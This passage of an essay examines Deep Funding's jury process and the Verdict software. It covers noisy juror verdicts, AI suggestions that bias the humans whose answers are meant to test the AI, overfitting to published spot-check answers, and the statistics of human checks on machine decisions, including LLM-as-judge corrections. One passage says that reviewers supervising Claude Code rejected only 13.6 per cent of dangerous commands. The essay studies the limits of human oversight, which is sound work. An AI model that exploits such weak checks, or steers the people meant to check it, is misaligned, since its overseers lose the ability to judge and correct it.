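Allan Niemerg, who built the later version of the jury software, describes both versions in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. In the first phase, the organisers collected about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors over roughly nine months. When two jurors compared the same pair of projects, they disagreed 40 per cent of the time about which was more valuable.

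Such noisy verdicts limit how well any model can predict them. If two jurors agree on 60 per cent of pairs, a model that always named the majority's choice would match a single juror at most about 72 per cent of the time (0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.6). A model that matched jurors 70 per cent of the time would be close to that limit, though its score might look mediocre.

Jurors also exaggerated the differences between projects. The median juror said that one project was 5 times as valuable as the other, but the shares that best fitted all the comparisons implied a median ratio of only 1.8. For example, suppose jurors say that A is worth five times B, B five times C, and A five times C. The first two answers imply that A is worth 25 times C, not five. A least-squares fit to the logarithms of these ratios makes each project about 2.9 times as valuable as the next.

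A single extreme answer can move a lot of money. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. This rating, combined with the other comparisons, gave Solidity about a quarter of the funding. The software didn't show jurors the consequences of their answers, so nobody knows whether the juror intended that result.

*deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), which covers 611 of the early comparisons, found that jurors agreed more often when the projects differed more. They agreed on 63 per cent of pairs among Ethereum's main components, and on 89 per cent among the more varied software that those components use. The lower figure comes from only 60 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 75 per cent. Jurors typically spent 2.8 minutes on a comparison of main components, and those who took longer didn't give noticeably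 different answers. The analysis concludes that jurors should make more decisions, faster. But the comparisons had no right answers to check against, so the data can't show whether the slower jurors judged better.

The payments depend on the formula as well as the jurors. David Gasquez, who took part in both the contest and the market, writes in *Deep Funding*, his notes on the scheme, that the choice of formula has a very large effect. In the pilot, one project received 30 per cent, which jurors thought unreasonable. Gasquez also points out that nobody tests whether the final shares are any good. The organisers can measure how well a model predicts the jury, but they have no independent measure of what the money achieved.

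### Suggestions on the juror's screen

The later software, called Verdict, was meant to make the jurors' work easier. For each pair of projects, it showed a short summary of both, along with an AI model's choice, its estimate of the ratio and its reasons. Niemerg wanted to give jurors a reference point they could accept or dispute, since the earlier jurors had no idea what a reasonable ratio looked like. Jurors liked the summaries more than any other feature, and some compared projects they might otherwise have skipped.

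Maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, had the different task of dividing credit among the software their own project depends on, which could mean 70 items. Verdict filled in all the weights beforehand, and a maintainer typically corrected four to seven of them. Niemerg reports that the AI nearly always identified the three to five most important items. Maintainers still made real corrections. One raised the weight of an item because of planned work that the AI didn't know about.

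These are good reasons if the goal is to divide the money sensibly, but the same verdicts also settle the bets and test the predictions. Suppose a model would match blind jurors 60 per cent of the time, but jurors who see its answer accept it in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest. The measured match rate is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80 per cent, although the model is no more accurate.

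In Verdict, the summaries influence jurors before they reach the suggestion. Niemerg generated the summaries with a language model that was given each project's approximate rank in an existing set of weights by Gasquez, so that the wording would reflect the project's importance. He also built the suggestions from those weights and instructed the model to depart from them in less than a tenth of cases. A juror who read the summaries but ignored the suggestion would still have absorbed part of the ranking.

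For the dependencies, the AI's weights were used both as the market's opening prices and as the numbers shown to maintainers. "The AI model and the juror tool ended up reinforcing each other," writes Niemerg, who sees this as an advantage. But if maintainers leave a number alone because it looks plausible, the market settles near its opening price and the AI appears to have been right.

One contestant, Anas, guessed in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that most jurors would edit only a few of the pre-filled weights, and so based a model mainly on those weights. In another entry in the same thread, the AI's ranking of each project's dependencies accounted for 60 per cent of the model's predictive gain. The maintainers may have deferred to the AI, or its ranking may simply have been good, and nobody can tell which without blind verdicts for comparison.

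Easier questions didn't solve the shortage of jurors either. About 50 people logged in to Verdict in three months, and roughly 20 finished. Most of the data came from people the organisers had approached personally. Niemerg now recommends funding a project only if someone connected with it completes the evaluation. That would bring in people who know the software well, but they would have a financial interest in the answers.

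### Simulated jurors and published answers

Niemerg also tried to simulate the ten most active jurors with a language model, and found the results poor. The simulated jurors tended to choose whichever project came first alphabetically, and they favoured round ratios such as 5 even where the underlying weights implied a different ratio. He used Gasquez's weights to counteract these biases.

The 45 jurors made 650 comparisons, or about 14 each, which may be too few to predict individual jurors. Predicting the jury as a whole seems easier. One entry in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* collected 612 comparisons from nine language models, without asking them to imitate anyone, and these predicted the jury's comparisons quite well. Averaging removes a lot of individual noise, as it did with Goldberg's 29 psychologists.

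One apparent success at imitating jurors shows why the answers to a spot check have to stay secret. About a week before the contest on dependencies ended, the organisers published the jury's weights for three projects, and the public leaderboard used the same three. An entrant called Ash had a model based on general features of the software, with an error of 0.36. Ash then studied where its results differed from the published answers, wrote explanations of those answers into a language model's instructions, and reduced the error to 0.075. Ash acknowledged that only the jury's unpublished verdicts could show whether the method worked on other projects.

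### What 300 checks can establish

Gitcoin promises in its overview that if a model systematically departs from human judgement, "it will be detected and excluded." Whether this happens depends on how many verdicts the organisers collect and how they choose the cases.

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen decisions without seeing the machine's answers, and then finds that the machine made no errors. If the machine were wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. A single error among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent.

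If n checks find no errors, the limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 checks without an error to show that errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000. Sampling takes so little work because the number of checks needed hardly depends on how many decisions the machine makes. But a machine that makes ten million decisions could still make almost 100,000 mistakes without exceeding the 1 per cent limit.

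The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. The testers who supervised Claude Code rejected only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. If 300 checks by such reviewers produced no objections, the rate of dangerous commands could still be as high as 7.3 per cent (1 per cent divided by 0.136). Showing reviewers the machine's answer also raises the possible error rate if it makes them overlook mistakes.

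In Deep Funding, the ten largest projects receive more money than the other 88 combined, so the organisers want more verdicts on those ten. They can collect them without biasing the average, as long as they know each project's chance of selection. If the jury judged all ten of the largest projects and a random 11 of the other 88, each of those 11 would count eight times in the average. But in Verdict, jurors chose the three projects they considered most valuable and could reject the others that the software offered them, so nobody knows each project's chance of selection.

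### Correcting predictions with real verdicts

Deep Funding uses its sample to find the predictor that comes closest to the jury, but it leaves that predictor's errors in place. A sample can also measure the errors and remove their average effect. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method, which for an average is very simple:

corrected average = average prediction for all cases − average of (prediction − real verdict) in the checked cases

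Suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers an expert would approve. A judge model rates 100,000 answers and approves 56 per cent. An expert then gives blind verdicts on another 400 random answers, which the judge model also rates. The judge model approves 220 of them and the expert approves 200, so the model's approval rate is too high by 20 in 400, or 5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 56 − 5 = 51 per cent.

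The 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (prediction − verdict)/n + variance of predictions/N)

where n is the number of checked cases and N the number of others. In this example it is 3.1 percentage points. Using the expert's 400 verdicts alone would give 50 per cent, with a margin of 4.9 points. Relying on the judge alone would give 56 per cent with a margin of only 0.3 points, which looks much more precise but misses the truth.

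The method needs no assumptions about how the predictor works, but the checked cases must be a random sample of the same kind of cases, and the predictor must not have learned from the verdicts on them. If the predictor had influenced those verdicts, the measured error would be too small, and so would the correction. The method also corrects only the average, so the company can learn that about half of the answers are bad, but not which ones.

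A poor predictor can make this estimate worse than one based on the expert's verdicts alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by giving the predictions less weight when they are less informative. The table compares the old chatbot with a better one, checked in the same way.

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and judge both approve | 190 | 330 |
| Only the judge approves | 30 | 20 |
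| Only the expert approves | 10 | 30 |
| Neither approves | 170 | 20 |
| Agreement | 90% | 87.5% |
| Margin of error, expert alone | 4.9 points | 2.9 points |
| Margin of error, original method | 3.1 points | 3.5 points |
| Margin of error, weighted method | 2.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Expert checks needed for the same margin without the judge | about 1,120 | about 470 |

The judge nearly triples the value of the expert's work for the old chatbot but adds only about a sixth for the new one, although agreement has hardly fallen. As with permission prompts, high agreement means little when the expert approves nearly everything. The reliability of the judge's rejections matters more, and 30 of the 50 answers it rejected were fine.

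*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared several corrections using real judge models. The weighted method was among those whose margins of error contained the true figure about as often as they should.

### Why better machines still need human labels

The new chatbot is an example of a general limit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge model is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of real verdicts needed by more than half.

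They first show that the judge can multiply the value of each real verdict by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), however many verdicts it supplies, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the real ones. They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the real verdicts no more often than the evaluated model is right.

To illustrate the second step, suppose a chatbot gets 40 of 400 answers wrong, and the judge also makes 40 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it catches all 40 wrong answers and its mistakes are all rejections of good ones. Half of its objections are then mistaken, ρ² is 0.44, and the 400 real verdicts are worth 720. A judge that also made 40 mistakes but approved some wrong answers would be less useful.

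The result depends on several conditions:

- Each verdict is a simple yes or no. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for the weighted method.
- The developer chooses the cases to check uniformly at random. Sampling some groups more heavily can help a little.
- The correction is unbiased and uses only the two sets of verdicts, without modelling which kinds of question the judge gets wrong.
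- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. The limit disappears where checking is much easier, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the evaluated model, the limit is looser. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could at best make each real verdict worth four.

In the paper's experiments on multiple-choice questions and conversations, the gain from yes-or-no judges was below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. When a judge could report its confidence, the gain slightly exceeded two for a model that was 5 per cent less accurate than the judge.

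Without real verdicts, a judge can even put models in the wrong order. Suppose it answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 84 right and four more, and model B gets the same 84 right and ten more. B is more accurate, but marked against the judge's answers, A scores 96 and B scores 90, because a model loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that comparisons between models are fragile even after a correction, because a correction that suits one model may not suit the other. A developer who compares two models should therefore collect real verdicts on both.

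Halving the cost of expert labels is still worthwhile. But as chatbots improve, a developer can't expect last year's judge to take over most of the experts' work. The same limit applies to hurried human raters if the developer wants a careful expert's verdict.

### Asking for a verdict before giving advice

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the order that Wu and Lin propose for judges, who would give a verdict before seeing the advice. They studied 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so some of them rejected advice that would have helped. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found its advice less useful.

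The extra step didn't make the radiologists slower overall. That is encouraging, although a study with 19 people could easily miss a modest delay. People who see the AI's answer first may use the time they save to check it.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested a similar idea with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In one design, people made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A company that chose its software by user preference would probably choose a version that encourages users to defer to the AI.

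Requiring a first answer in every case could be a mistake, because people may cling to it. A random sample is enough to measure the predictor, and in that sample the first answer should be the one that counts. At the early jurors' typical speed of 2.8 minutes per comparison, 300 blind comparisons would take 14 hours, or 42 minutes for each of the 20 people who finished Verdict. Jurors who wrote careful explanations would need longer.

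The organisers could keep the summaries, as long as whoever wrote them didn't know the projects' expected ranks. Verdict could show its suggestion after the juror had answered, and record whether she changed her mind. The first answers would settle the bets, but the revised ones could still guide the payments if jurors agreed that the suggestions contained something they had missed.
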